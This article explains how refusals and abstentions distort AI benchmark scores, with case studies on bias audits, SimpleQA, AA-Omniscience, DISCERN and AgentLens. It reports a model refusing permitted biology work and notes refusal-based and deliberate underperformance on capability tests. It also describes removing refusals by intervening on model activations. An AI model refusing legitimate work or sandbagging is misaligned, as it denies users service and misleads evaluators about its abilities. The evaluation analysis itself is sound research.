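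Worst-case bounds show how much discarding refusals could matter. One measure is the share of completions that a sexism detector flagged but a toxicity classifier passed. For prompts about women without added context, this share fell from 5.5% with GPT-4 to 0.4% with GPT-5. If the detector would have flagged every completion that GPT-5 refused to write, GPT-5's share would be about 12%. For prompts about men, the same calculation raises the share from 0.0% to only 0.6%. The share did fall in the text that users received, but it is unknown whether GPT-5 would have written less sexist text if it had answered every prompt.

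### Errors in detecting refusals

A refusal rate is accurate only if the audit detects refusals correctly. Kashif and colleagues found that 20 of Llama's refusals in the action set spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, while their filter searched for the straight one. All 20 were responses to prompts about North Koreans. Without a correction, the refusal count for North Koreans drops from 58 to 38 while the count for Americans stays at 33, so the ratio falls from 1.76 to 1.15. The audit would also have counted the 20 missed refusals as unbiased answers about North Koreans.

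The same error can distort comparisons between models. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), curly apostrophes affected 134 responses from o3 and none from GPT-4o. Phrase lists may also work less well on newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 refusals without an explanation were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

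Detectors can also overcount refusals. The phrase-matching detector in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) agreed with human labels 80% of the time and overstated the refusal rate. Language models used as judges can make the same error. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people reviewed 500 responses that a judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges from different developers agreed closely on refusals, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are accurate.

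When a refusal detector makes errors at the same rate for both groups, the measured gap between their refusal rates shrinks but keeps the same direction. Error rates that differ between groups can create a gap or hide one, so auditors need to check a sample from each group by hand, including responses the detector did not flag as refusals.

How an audit defines refusal can change its result even when detection is accurate. Haq and Saldías checked 504 responses and found that their phrase list made no false detections and caught 98.5% of refusals. But only 38 of the 1,743 responses it flagged were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Users who said they were white received the most explicit refusals (15), while users who said they were Black received the most evasions (630). An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would have wrongly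 concluded that white users were served worst. Some of the evasions may reflect confusion rather than caution, since the prompts were unfinished sentences, but the user gets no completion either way.

### The Silenced Bias Benchmark

Another response is to make the model refuse less, then examine its answers. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) object that many fairness tests count a refusal as a fair answer. Their Silenced Bias Benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice questions, each of which names ten groups and asks which is most likely to be, for example, a strong job candidate or a terrorist. They weaken the model's tendency to refuse by intervening on its internal activity. The share of questions with a valid answer in at least one of several attempts rose from 20% to 100% for one Llama 2 model, and from 13% to 94% for a Qwen model.

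The benchmark then measures how unevenly the model chooses among the groups. Llama 3.1 named Americans as the strong job candidate in about 91% of its answers, 810% more often than the 10% that equal treatment would imply. The Qwen model chose overweight people for most of the negative roles.

These figures describe an altered model in a hypothetical setting where it rarely refuses, much like an estimate of what patients' quality of life would have been if nobody had died. They are useful to someone who worries that a jailbreak or further training will remove the refusals, or that the same preferences affect the model's other answers. They don't show how the released model treats people now. Refusing is the right answer to a question about which nationality is most likely to produce a terrorist, and it doesn't deny anyone a service.

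It is also unclear whether the intervention reveals preferences or partly creates them. Himelstein and colleagues found that it left scores on an established bias test mostly unchanged. But the refusal rate on ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69% in that test, so most of the answers compared were probably ones the model would have given anyway. Better evidence that the preferences already existed comes from the unaltered model, whose internal activity differed between the answers it later preferred and the others.

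Even if the preferences are genuine, the benchmark can't detect the gap that Kashif and colleagues found, because each question lists all ten groups together and a refusal therefore applies to all of them equally.

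## Factual questions that a model may decline

In the bias audits, a refusal usually left someone without help. With factual questions, declining can be the right response, because "I don't know" is more useful than a confident wrong answer. A conditional score therefore has a legitimate use here, though it can still mislead when models decline at different rates.

### Four measures from the same results

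SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Graders mark each response as right, wrong or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the ideal model gets as many questions right as possible with as few wrong answers as possible. Four common measures combine these counts differently:

- Accuracy is right answers divided by all questions. It is a whole-set score that counts a declined question as zero.
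- Accuracy among attempted questions is right answers divided by right plus wrong answers. It is a conditional score.
- The error rate is wrong answers divided by all questions.
- The "hallucination rate" on some leaderboards is wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models. The last two rows of the table follow from the first three.

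| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | 46% (22 of 48) | 24% (24 of 99) |
| Hallucination rate | 33% (26 of 78) | 99% (75 of 76) |

o4-mini does better than gpt-5-thinking-mini only on accuracy. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 of every 100 questions, and it could have overtaken o4-mini by guessing correctly on 3 of those. OpenAI argues that ranking models by accuracy encourages guessing. A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses, and no chance if it says it doesn't know.

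gpt-5-thinking-mini's higher accuracy on attempted questions, 46% against 24% for o4-mini, doesn't show that it can answer more questions correctly. If all of o4-mini's right answers were to questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted, o4-mini would have scored 50% on those questions. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the two models' answers question by question. The 46% still matters to someone who has received an answer from gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it means that an answer to a question like these is more likely to be wrong than right.

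### What the hallucination rate leaves out

The company Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate on its leaderboard for AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the rate as the likelihood of a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one. The formula also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. The denominator shrinks as a model gets more questions right, so the rate can be high for a model that makes few mistakes. The table shows three invented models on 100 questions.

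| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Model A has twice as many right answers as Model B and fewer wrong ones, but its hallucination rate is twice as high. A model that never declines and gives no partly correct answers has a hallucination rate of 100% even if it gets only one question wrong.

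Model C is the same as A except that it declines 20 questions that A gets right. It makes as many mistakes as A, but its hallucination rate is half as high. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models. Model A would earn 8.0 index points from these two components, and C would earn 8.5 despite withholding right answers.

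Real results can diverge in a similar way. In 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 39% and 64% for Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues put Haiku in a group with lower knowledge but higher reliability. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers, about 22 per 100 questions against Grok's 39. But setting partly correct answers aside, only about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, against 50% of Grok's, so a user who received an answer had slightly more reason to trust Grok's.

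The rate is also easy to misread. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 88% applies only to the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so about 40% of all its responses were wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, reports the 88% but defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, which can't be right for a model with 54% accuracy.

### The risk-coverage curve

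Selective prediction, the approach behind the image classifiers that reject some photographs, deals with unequal coverage by drawing a curve:

1. The evaluator has the model answer every question and records a confidence for each answer.
2. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident.
3. The evaluator keeps the most confident 20%, say, as if the model had declined the rest, and works out the risk, which is the share of kept answers that are wrong.
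4. The evaluator repeats this for other cut-offs up to 100% and plots risk against coverage.

Here are two more invented models, each answering 100 questions.

| Coverage | Wrong answers, model D | Risk, model D | Wrong answers, model E | Risk, model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 3 | 15% |
| 40% | 3 | 7.5% | 7 | 17.5% |
| 60% | 8 | 13% | 12 | 20% |
| 80% | 18 | 22.5% | 18 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 32 | 32% | 24 | 24% |

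Model E gets more questions right when it answers everything, but D's confidence better predicts which of its answers are right. D is the better choice for a product that can pass 60% of questions to a person, and E for one that has to answer them all.

Suppose D's developer sets it to decline 60 questions and E's developer lets it answer everything. D would then get 92.5% of its attempted questions right, and E 76%. If D also answered everything, it would get 68% right and trail E, so its whole lead comes from declining. Comparing the models at the same coverage removes this advantage. If nobody knows what coverage a product will need, evaluators can compare the models' full accuracy-coverage curves, though if the curves cross, neither model is better at every coverage level.

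The SimpleQA results give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve. Risk is 54% at 48% coverage for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% at 99% coverage for o4-mini. For o4-mini to match gpt-5-thinking-mini at 48% coverage, 22 of its 24 right answers per 100 questions would have to be among the 48 answers with the highest confidence. This is possible, but only if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones unusually well.

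Drawing the full curve requires a useful measure of confidence, which is hard to get by asking the model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used a prompt adapted from SimpleQA to get a best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Models from several developers consistently reported high confidence in wrong answers. When they said they didn't know, their confidence was almost always near zero, so the number added little information.

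The curve depends only on the order of the answers, so overconfidence alone would not spoil it, but tied confidence scores are more of a problem. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a test of answering from supplied documents, more than 73% of predictions came with maximum confidence, although accuracy was between 40% and 69%. An evaluator cannot rank tied answers, so most of a curve drawn from such predictions would be uninformative. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes methods that instead measure how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. It also warns that automatic grading can mark a valid answer wrong because the answer key lacks that wording, which would overstate the risk.

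### Putting a price on wrong answers

Evaluators can also penalise mistakes directly. In the research paper behind OpenAI's article, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and scoring each response as follows:

- 1 for a right answer
- 0 for declining
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

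q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if q is greater than t, so to maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for t = 0.75, which doesn't fit their formula. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, answering it gains 0.4 points on average at t = 0.5 but loses 2 points on average at t = 0.9.

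At t = 0, mistakes carry no penalty and the score is plain accuracy, so declining can never score higher than guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

The penalised score is calculated over the whole question set, so a model can't improve it just by removing hard questions from the denominator. The table gives this score for the SimpleQA results, per 100 questions.

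| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

For any threshold above about 0.04, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. The negative scores mean that either model would have done better by declining every question, but they are harsh because the penalties were applied after the models had answered. A model that knew about a 9-point penalty might have declined far more often.

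This is why Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold. Otherwise, a model that judges its own knowledge well can still score lower for being more or less cautious than the evaluator. They also suggest checking how accuracy and errors change across several stated thresholds. The results would provide points on a risk-coverage curve without relying on the model's reported confidence.

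The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model will be used. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a general benchmark can't reflect every such difference. Reporting results at several thresholds lets readers choose the one closest to their own use.

### Leaderboard results in late 2026

AA-Omniscience's main score is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, which is the penalised score with t = 0.5. Its prompt tells models that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention a confidence threshold in it. A model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would lower its expected score by declining questions it had a 70% chance of getting right.

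When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have come fourth. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a revised set of 3,000. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

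The published figures are enough to work out approximate results for two of these models, leaving partly correct answers out of the last column.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Accuracy among attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |

Fable has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but Carbon gives about a fifth as many wrong answers. With the same responses, Fable would have the higher penalised score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold below 0.35. The last column is a fair guide to how much to trust each model's answers on questions like these. It doesn't show that Carbon knows more, because Carbon attempted under two-thirds of the questions and Fable attempted about nine-tenths.

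Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' earlier leaderboard, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score. MiniCPM5-1B probably answered few questions correctly and declined nearly all the rest.

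Changes in the hallucination rate between model versions can be misleading too. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so wrong answers increased only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and the net score stayed at 43.4. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate was 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its AA-Omniscience result improved by 7 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

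Some of these scores combine the work of two models. When Anthropic's safety checks flag a request, its service sends the request to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5. The resulting score reflects the service a customer gets, but does not exactly measure which questions Fable 5 would answer correctly or decline on its own.

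### When models decline different questions

Neither equal coverage nor a penalty ensures that two models attempted the same questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two models each attempt 60. The first attempts all the easy questions and gets 45 right, then attempts 10 hard ones and gets 3 right. The second attempts 10 easy questions and gets them all right, then attempts all the hard ones and gets 38 right. Each has 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so they tie on every measure in this section, including the penalised score at any threshold. But the first model got 30% of the hard questions it attempted right, while the second got 76%.

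Evaluators can compare the models on the questions that both attempted, but in this example there could be as few as 20. They can also tell both models to give a best guess on every question. The guesses would indicate how much each model knows, although a model might answer differently when told to guess than it would if it were less cautious.

A test can also check whether a model declines the right questions by including some that it should decline and others that it should answer. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions that all the frontier models they tested had answered correctly from a supplied passage. They then altered the questions or passages to create 1,600 test cases, some with minor flaws that a model should see past and others with contradictions or missing facts that made declining correct. GPT-4o failed to decline only 4.3% of the cases it should have declined,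 but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Both groups of cases were fixed in advance, so declining a case doesn't remove it from either rate's denominator. However, the original questions were all easy for leading models, so the results may not carry over to the obscure facts in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

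## DISCERN: a science benchmark in which one model refused over a third of the tasks

A model may also decline legitimate work well within its ability. Claude Fable 5 did this on DISCERN, a September 2026 benchmark of biological data analysis, and finished only 110 of the 203 tasks. Its average on those 110 was among the highest of any model tested, but the tasks it finished were far from a random sample.

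### Three levels and an unranked model

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, gave AI agents tasks based on real, public datasets from eight fields of life science, which they call tracks. The tasks have three levels:

- At level one (79 tasks), the agent checks whether a dataset is fit to analyse. Most datasets contain a planted defect, such as genetic positions that refer to the wrong version of the human genome, but eight are sound.
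- At level two (102 tasks in 24 families), the agent runs an analysis that may go wrong without any error message, for example because a program's default setting doesn't suit the data.
- At level three (22 tasks), the agent reads a file of evidence and decides whether to propose a hypothesis. If it does, it defends the hypothesis against three rounds of criticism from other models.

Scores run from 0 to 100. Huang and colleagues rank eight models, from GPT-6 Astra with an overall score of 78.1 to GPT-4.1 with 39.8. They leave Fable out of the ranking because its coverage is incomplete.

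| Level | Tasks Fable answered | Coverage | Fable's conditional score | Highest ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 of 79 | 63.3% | 83.3 | GPT-6 Astra, 86.1 |
| Two | 58 of 102 | 56.9% | 83.8 | Claude Opus 5, 81.7 |
| Three | 2 of 22 | 9.1% | 76.1 | GPT-6 Astra, 72.8 |

These conditional scores would place Fable fourth at level one and first at the other two levels. The level-three score rests on only two tasks. Coverage at that level can't be used as a measure of refusals, because Huang and colleagues followed a protocol that stopped after refusals, so they tried only seven of the 22 tasks on Fable and did not run the other 15.

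If every unanswered task counted as zero, Fable's overall score would be very low, partly because DISCERN scores each track as the geometric mean of its three level scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. Fable answered level-three tasks in at most two of the eight tracks, so at least six tracks would score zero and its overall score could not exceed 25.

### Worst-case ranges

Worst-case bounds, which give every missing score the lowest and then the highest possible value, show where Fable might have finished if it had attempted everything:

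level one: 0.633 × 83.3 = 53, up to 53 + 36.7 = 89

level two: 0.569 × 83.8 = 48, up to 48 + 43.1 = 91

At both levels, the range runs from eighth place among nine models to first.

The ranges are rough because coverage and the conditional scores use different weights. Coverage counts every task equally. The conditional scores at these levels give equal weight to each of five tracks, regardless of how many tasks Fable answered in each, and leave out three tracks in which it completed too little to score. At level two, each family also counts equally within its track. Calculating exact ranges would require applying the benchmark's weights to the results for each task.

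A break-even calculation is more informative than the full range. To match Astra at level one, Fable would have needed an average of about 91 on the tasks it didn't answer, well above the 83.3 it scored on those it did. To match Opus at level two, it would have needed about 79, which is 5 points below its score on the tasks it answered. Fable's apparent lead at level two therefore holds only if the missing tasks were no more than slightly harder for it.

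### Were the scores missing at random?

A model could attempt a refused task if nothing stopped it, so methods for missing data are easier to justify here than in trials where patients die. Many of them assume that scores are missing at random. This means that among tasks with the same recorded characteristics, X, the ones the model refused would have had the same average score as the ones it answered:

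E[Y | R = 0, X] = E[Y | R = 1, X]

Here R is 1 if the model answers the task, and Y is the score its answer gets or would get. If refusals were unrelated to anything that affects the score, evaluators could ignore X and use the conditional score to estimate the score for the whole set.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the tasks Fable refused at the first two levels were harder than the ones it answered. They measured a task's difficulty as 1 minus the average share of the credit that the eight ranked models earned on it. Mean difficulty was 0.309 for the 73 refused tasks and 0.262 for the 108 answered ones, and the difference was not significant in a rank test (p = 0.47).

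However, the refusals were strongly clustered by subject. The tasks fall into 32 groups, one for each level-one track and one for each of the 24 level-two families. Fable refused every task in 12 groups, none in 16, and some in only four. It refused all ten level-one tasks on protein structure, which were easy for the other models, with a mean difficulty of about 0.13. It answered all four tasks on linking predicted gene activity to disease, which had a mean difficulty of about 0.67. At least four of the tasks it refused had perfect scores from all eight ranked models.

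Huang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but Anthropic's description of its safeguards suggests one. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), separate AI classifiers monitor Fable's work and block requests that touch on sensitive biology. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology blocked because it feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. An update in August cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says Fable models still block professional biology and drug development. Such a filter would respond much more to a task's subject than to its difficulty, which fits the pattern in DISCERN. Coverage would also depend on when evaluators ran the test, because Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model.

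### Why a non-significant test does not fill the gaps

A p-value of 0.47 means that a difference in difficulty at least this large would be common if refusals had nothing to do with difficulty. It doesn't show that the difference is zero, or too small to matter. Suppose Fable would have scored 4.7 points lower on the refused tasks, in line with the measured difference of 0.047. Its level-two score would then be

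0.569 × 83.8 + 0.431 × 79.1 = 81.8

That is almost exactly Opus's 81.7. A difference that the test couldn't distinguish from chance is large enough to remove Fable's lead.

The test's 181 tasks also amount to something closer to 32 independent observations, because tasks in the same family share data and methods, and Fable usually either refused or answered the whole family. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the p-value as descriptive.

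A rank test can also miss a pattern that isn't a steady rise or fall. When Huang and colleagues divided the tasks into fifths by difficulty, Fable refused about half the tasks in the two extreme fifths (48.6% and 50.0%) and between 27.8% and 41.7% in the three middle ones. In a rank test, refusals at one end of the scale partly offset refusals at the other.

Whether the refused tasks were harder or easier depends on how the tasks are grouped. Across all tasks, the refused ones were slightly harder, but within the four tracks where Fable both answered and refused tasks, they were slightly easier than the others in the same track, by 0.043.

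Even a perfect test of difficulty could not check the main assumption, that scores are missing at random, because it concerns the scores Fable would have had on the tasks it refused. Eight other models might find protein and genetics tasks equally hard while Fable was much better at one than the other. Huang and colleagues say that the test result neither shows that the scores are missing at random nor makes Fable's conditional scores comparable with other models' full scores.

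### Inverse-probability weighting

When refusal depends on recorded characteristics, statisticians often correct for it with inverse-probability weighting. They estimate π(X), the probability that the model answers a task with characteristics X, and give each answered task a weight of 1/π(X). Over n assigned tasks, the estimate of the whole-set average is

(1/n) × the sum of Y/π(X) over the answered tasks

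Suppose a test has 50 chemistry tasks and 50 biology tasks. A model answers 40 of the chemistry tasks, with an average score of 90, and 10 of the biology tasks, with an average of 60. Its conditional score is 84. The probabilities of answering are 0.8 and 0.2, so each chemistry answer gets a weight of 1.25 and each biology answer a weight of 5. The weighted average is

(40 × 1.25 × 90 + 10 × 5 × 60) / 100 = 75

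This estimate is correct if the ten biology tasks that the model attempted are typical of all 50, which is again the missing-at-random assumption. The method also requires positivity, meaning that the model has some chance of answering every kind of task. If it refused all 50 biology tasks, there would be no biology answers to give extra weight to, and the resulting estimate of 90 would apply only to chemistry.

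DISCERN violates positivity on a large scale because Fable refused every task in 12 of the 32 task groups. If answered tasks were weighted by task group, those 12 groups would contribute nothing, and the 16 groups that Fable answered in full would get a weight of 1. Weighting could correct for refusals only in the four groups where Fable answered some tasks and refused others, and the result would describe only 20 of the 32 groups.

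An evaluator could avoid zero probabilities by basing the weights on a broader characteristic, such as difficulty alone. Fable answered between 50% and 72% of the tasks in each fifth of the difficulty scale, so the weights would lie between about 1.4 and 2. However, a genetics task could then represent an equally difficult protein task, even though Fable's refusals clearly depended on the field.

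Huang and colleagues had the same problem when they used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate such probabilities, to relate refusal to track and level. The regression did not converge, and they did not use the results. When every task in a category has the same outcome, the fit keeps improving as the estimated probability approaches 0 or 1, so the coefficient has no finite best value.

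One could also predict Fable's missing scores from other models' scores on the same tasks. This works without answers from every field, but it assumes that Fable's strengths relative to other models carry over from one field to another. DISCERN's results make that doubtful. GLM-5.3, for example, scored 100 on level-one protein tasks and 3.5 on level-two tasks about gene-editing screens. Huang and colleagues also measured how consistently the eight models ranked across tracks, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and unrelated rankings average 0.125. Consistency was 0.39 for the correctness of level-two analyses and 0.15 for accepting sound data at level one.

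### Handing refused tasks to another model

Huang and colleagues fill the gaps differently for one row of their leaderboard. They keep Fable's result on each task it completed and use Claude Opus 5's recorded result on the others, which makes the row a whole-set score with Opus's score as the stated value for each gap.

| | Claude Opus 5 alone | Fable, with Opus for the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Level one | 85.3 | 81.9 |
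| Level two | 81.7 | 79.1 |
| Level three | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| Overall | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| Cost per task | $1.34 | $1.17 |

The combined score of 74.9 estimates how well a service would do if it tried Fable first and passed refused tasks to Opus. This is useful for customers to know, because Anthropic's apps also pass blocked requests to an Opus model. But developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal unless they set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

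The combined results only approximate a real service. Huang and colleagues combined finished results, so Opus always started a task from the beginning, whereas a live service could switch models partway through. They also used Opus's results for the level-three tasks that they never gave to Fable, though Fable might have answered some of them.

The combined score is a poor measure of Fable's own ability because 92 of the results behind it came from Opus. But comparing it with Opus's own score shows how the two models did on the tasks Fable answered. Both scores use the same results for the tasks Fable didn't answer, so any difference must come from the tasks it did. At level two the combined score is 2.6 points lower than Opus's, and Fable answered roughly 57% of the tasks, so it scored about 2.6 / 0.569 = 4.6 points lower than Opus on those tasks. The same calculation for level one gives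 a deficit of about 5.4 points. The benchmark's weighting makes these figures approximate but doesn't change which model scored higher.

Fable's conditional score of 83.8 at level two therefore beats Opus's 81.7 only because Opus's average includes the tasks Fable refused. Opus did better by about 5 points on the tasks both models answered, which are the always-answered items for this pair, though a gap of that size on 50 or 60 related tasks could be partly chance. At level three, the combined row does better than Opus alone, but all of the gain comes from two tasks.

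### Novelty per submitted hypothesis

Conditional scores also affect the models that DISCERN ranks. At level three, a model may decline to propose a hypothesis on the grounds that the evidence is too weak. Graders rate the novelty of submitted hypotheses only, so a model's average novelty is conditional on submitting one. The table compares four models, with both novelty scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

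| Model | Hypotheses submitted | Novelty per hypothesis | Novelty per eligible task | Level-three score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 20 | 66.7 | 3.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 22 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 of 22 | 40.0 | 27.3 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 of 21 | 41.2 | 33.3 | 63.0 |

Sol and Opus have nearly the same novelty score per hypothesis, at 41.7 and 41.2. But Sol submitted a hypothesis on 18.2% of its eligible tasks and Opus on 81.0%, so Opus's novelty score per task was more than four times Sol's. Astra has the highest score per hypothesis and the lowest per task of the eight ranked models, but the per-hypothesis score is based on a single hypothesis.

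Huang and colleagues call the score per eligible task "novelty yield". This whole-set score counts declining as zero, which suits a laboratory looking for ideas to test but is unfair to a model that declines because the evidence is too weak. In 14 of the 19 cases where Astra declined, it explained why the evidence did not justify a hypothesis. But it declined every eligible task in which the evidence contradicted its stated expectations, so its record doesn't show that it can tell strong evidence from weak.

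The main level-three score has the opposite tendency. It averages a submitted hypothesis's marks for use of evidence, reasoning and novelty. When a model gives a justified reason for declining, graders leave novelty out and cap the score at 83.3. Novelty was usually the weakest part, averaging 30.1 across all 94 submitted hypotheses. A hypothesis with perfect marks for evidence and reasoning but average novelty would score 76.7, less than the 83.3 possible for declining. This may help explain why Astra, which submitted one hypothesis, came first at level three, while Opus, which submitted the most, came sixth of eight.

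### Testing a version that does not refuse

Evaluators can avoid estimating the missing scores if they can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If separate classifiers block the requests, evaluators can run the same model without them. Claude Mythos 5 is such a version of Fable 5, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) but some safeguards lifted. Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. Running DISCERN on it would show what Fable could do on many of the refused tasks. Huang and colleagues have applied to an Anthropic programme that gives verified life-science researchers access under less restrictive safeguards, and plan to report any results separately.

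Anthropic's cybersecurity results differed greatly depending on which version was tested. Mythos 5 scored far above the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers sent its cybersecurity requests to that model. The Fable result therefore reflects what an ordinary user gets, and the Mythos result is the relevant one for judging what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

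Switching off the classifiers doesn't prevent refusals that the model itself has learned. To avoid these, developers test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model turn down harmful requests. They do this mainly to measure dangerous capabilities, because refusals could make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that several of its biological and chemical weapons tests were prone to "refusal-based underperformance", so Anthropic took several scores from a helpful-only version.

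One test in this group covers virology knowledge. Mythos 5.1's reported score was 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. If an equally knowledgeable model had refused two-thirds of the questions at random, counting refusals as wrong would have reduced its score to 0.19, making it appear to know less than the experts.

Tests of online influence campaigns show the same problem. Anthropic reports that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run a campaign, so the test could not show whether it was able to. The helpful-only version tried but fell well short of the ability needed to run one by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored higher, within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls that result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and uses simulated people as targets.

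A helpful-only version still gives imperfect evidence about the released model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version and did not directly compare its performance with the final model's, though it expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also considered refusing or underperformed on a small share of sensitive biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Deliberate underperformance would be harder to correct for than refusal, because a weak answer enters the average without any sign that the model could have done better.

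Removing refusal training can also change a model's answers. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on weapons-related tasks found that it made overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as reliable figures. Anthropic says these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. In that case, the helpful-only version's scores could understate what the final model would achieve if someone bypassed its safeguards.

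Developers can partly check this by running the two versions on tasks that both will answer, such as harmless biology problems requiring similar skills. Similar scores would support using the helpful-only results for the refused tasks, although the versions might still differ on those. Outside researchers usually can't make this comparison, because developers rarely release helpful-only versions of their leading models.

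## AgentLens: the quality of coding runs that passed

In DISCERN, refusals determined which tasks entered Claude Fable 5's average. A similar selection occurs when evaluators judge how well an agent works only from its successful runs. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models this way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent passes a task if its code change passes tests it never saw. GPT-4o passed least often of the eight models, but its passing runs had the third-highest average quality.

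### Scoring the route to a fix

One agent may find the faulty line, correct it and run the tests, while another keeps trying similar edits until something works. Both get the same pass. To tell them apart, Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs on 60 tasks, all using the same agent software, OpenHands, and scored them in three steps:

1. A program labels each action as exploration (such as reading files), implementation (editing code), verification (such as running tests) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping).
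2. For each task, the program merges five passing runs, which may come from any of the models, into a branching map of known routes to a fix. It never includes the run it is about to score.
3. The program compares the run with the map and gives it a score from 0 to 100.

Half of the score is split equally between how much of the closest known route the run covers and whether it moves forward from exploring to editing to testing, without backtracking or blind retries. Most of the rest depends on whether the run goes through the same stages as the reference in a similar order. Passing the tests adds 10 points.

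On one task, a GPT-4o run passed with a score of 88. It found the faulty call, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change. A GPT-4.1 run also passed but scored 22, and most of its 34 steps were repeated reading and searching. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run that scores below 47 a Lucky Pass.

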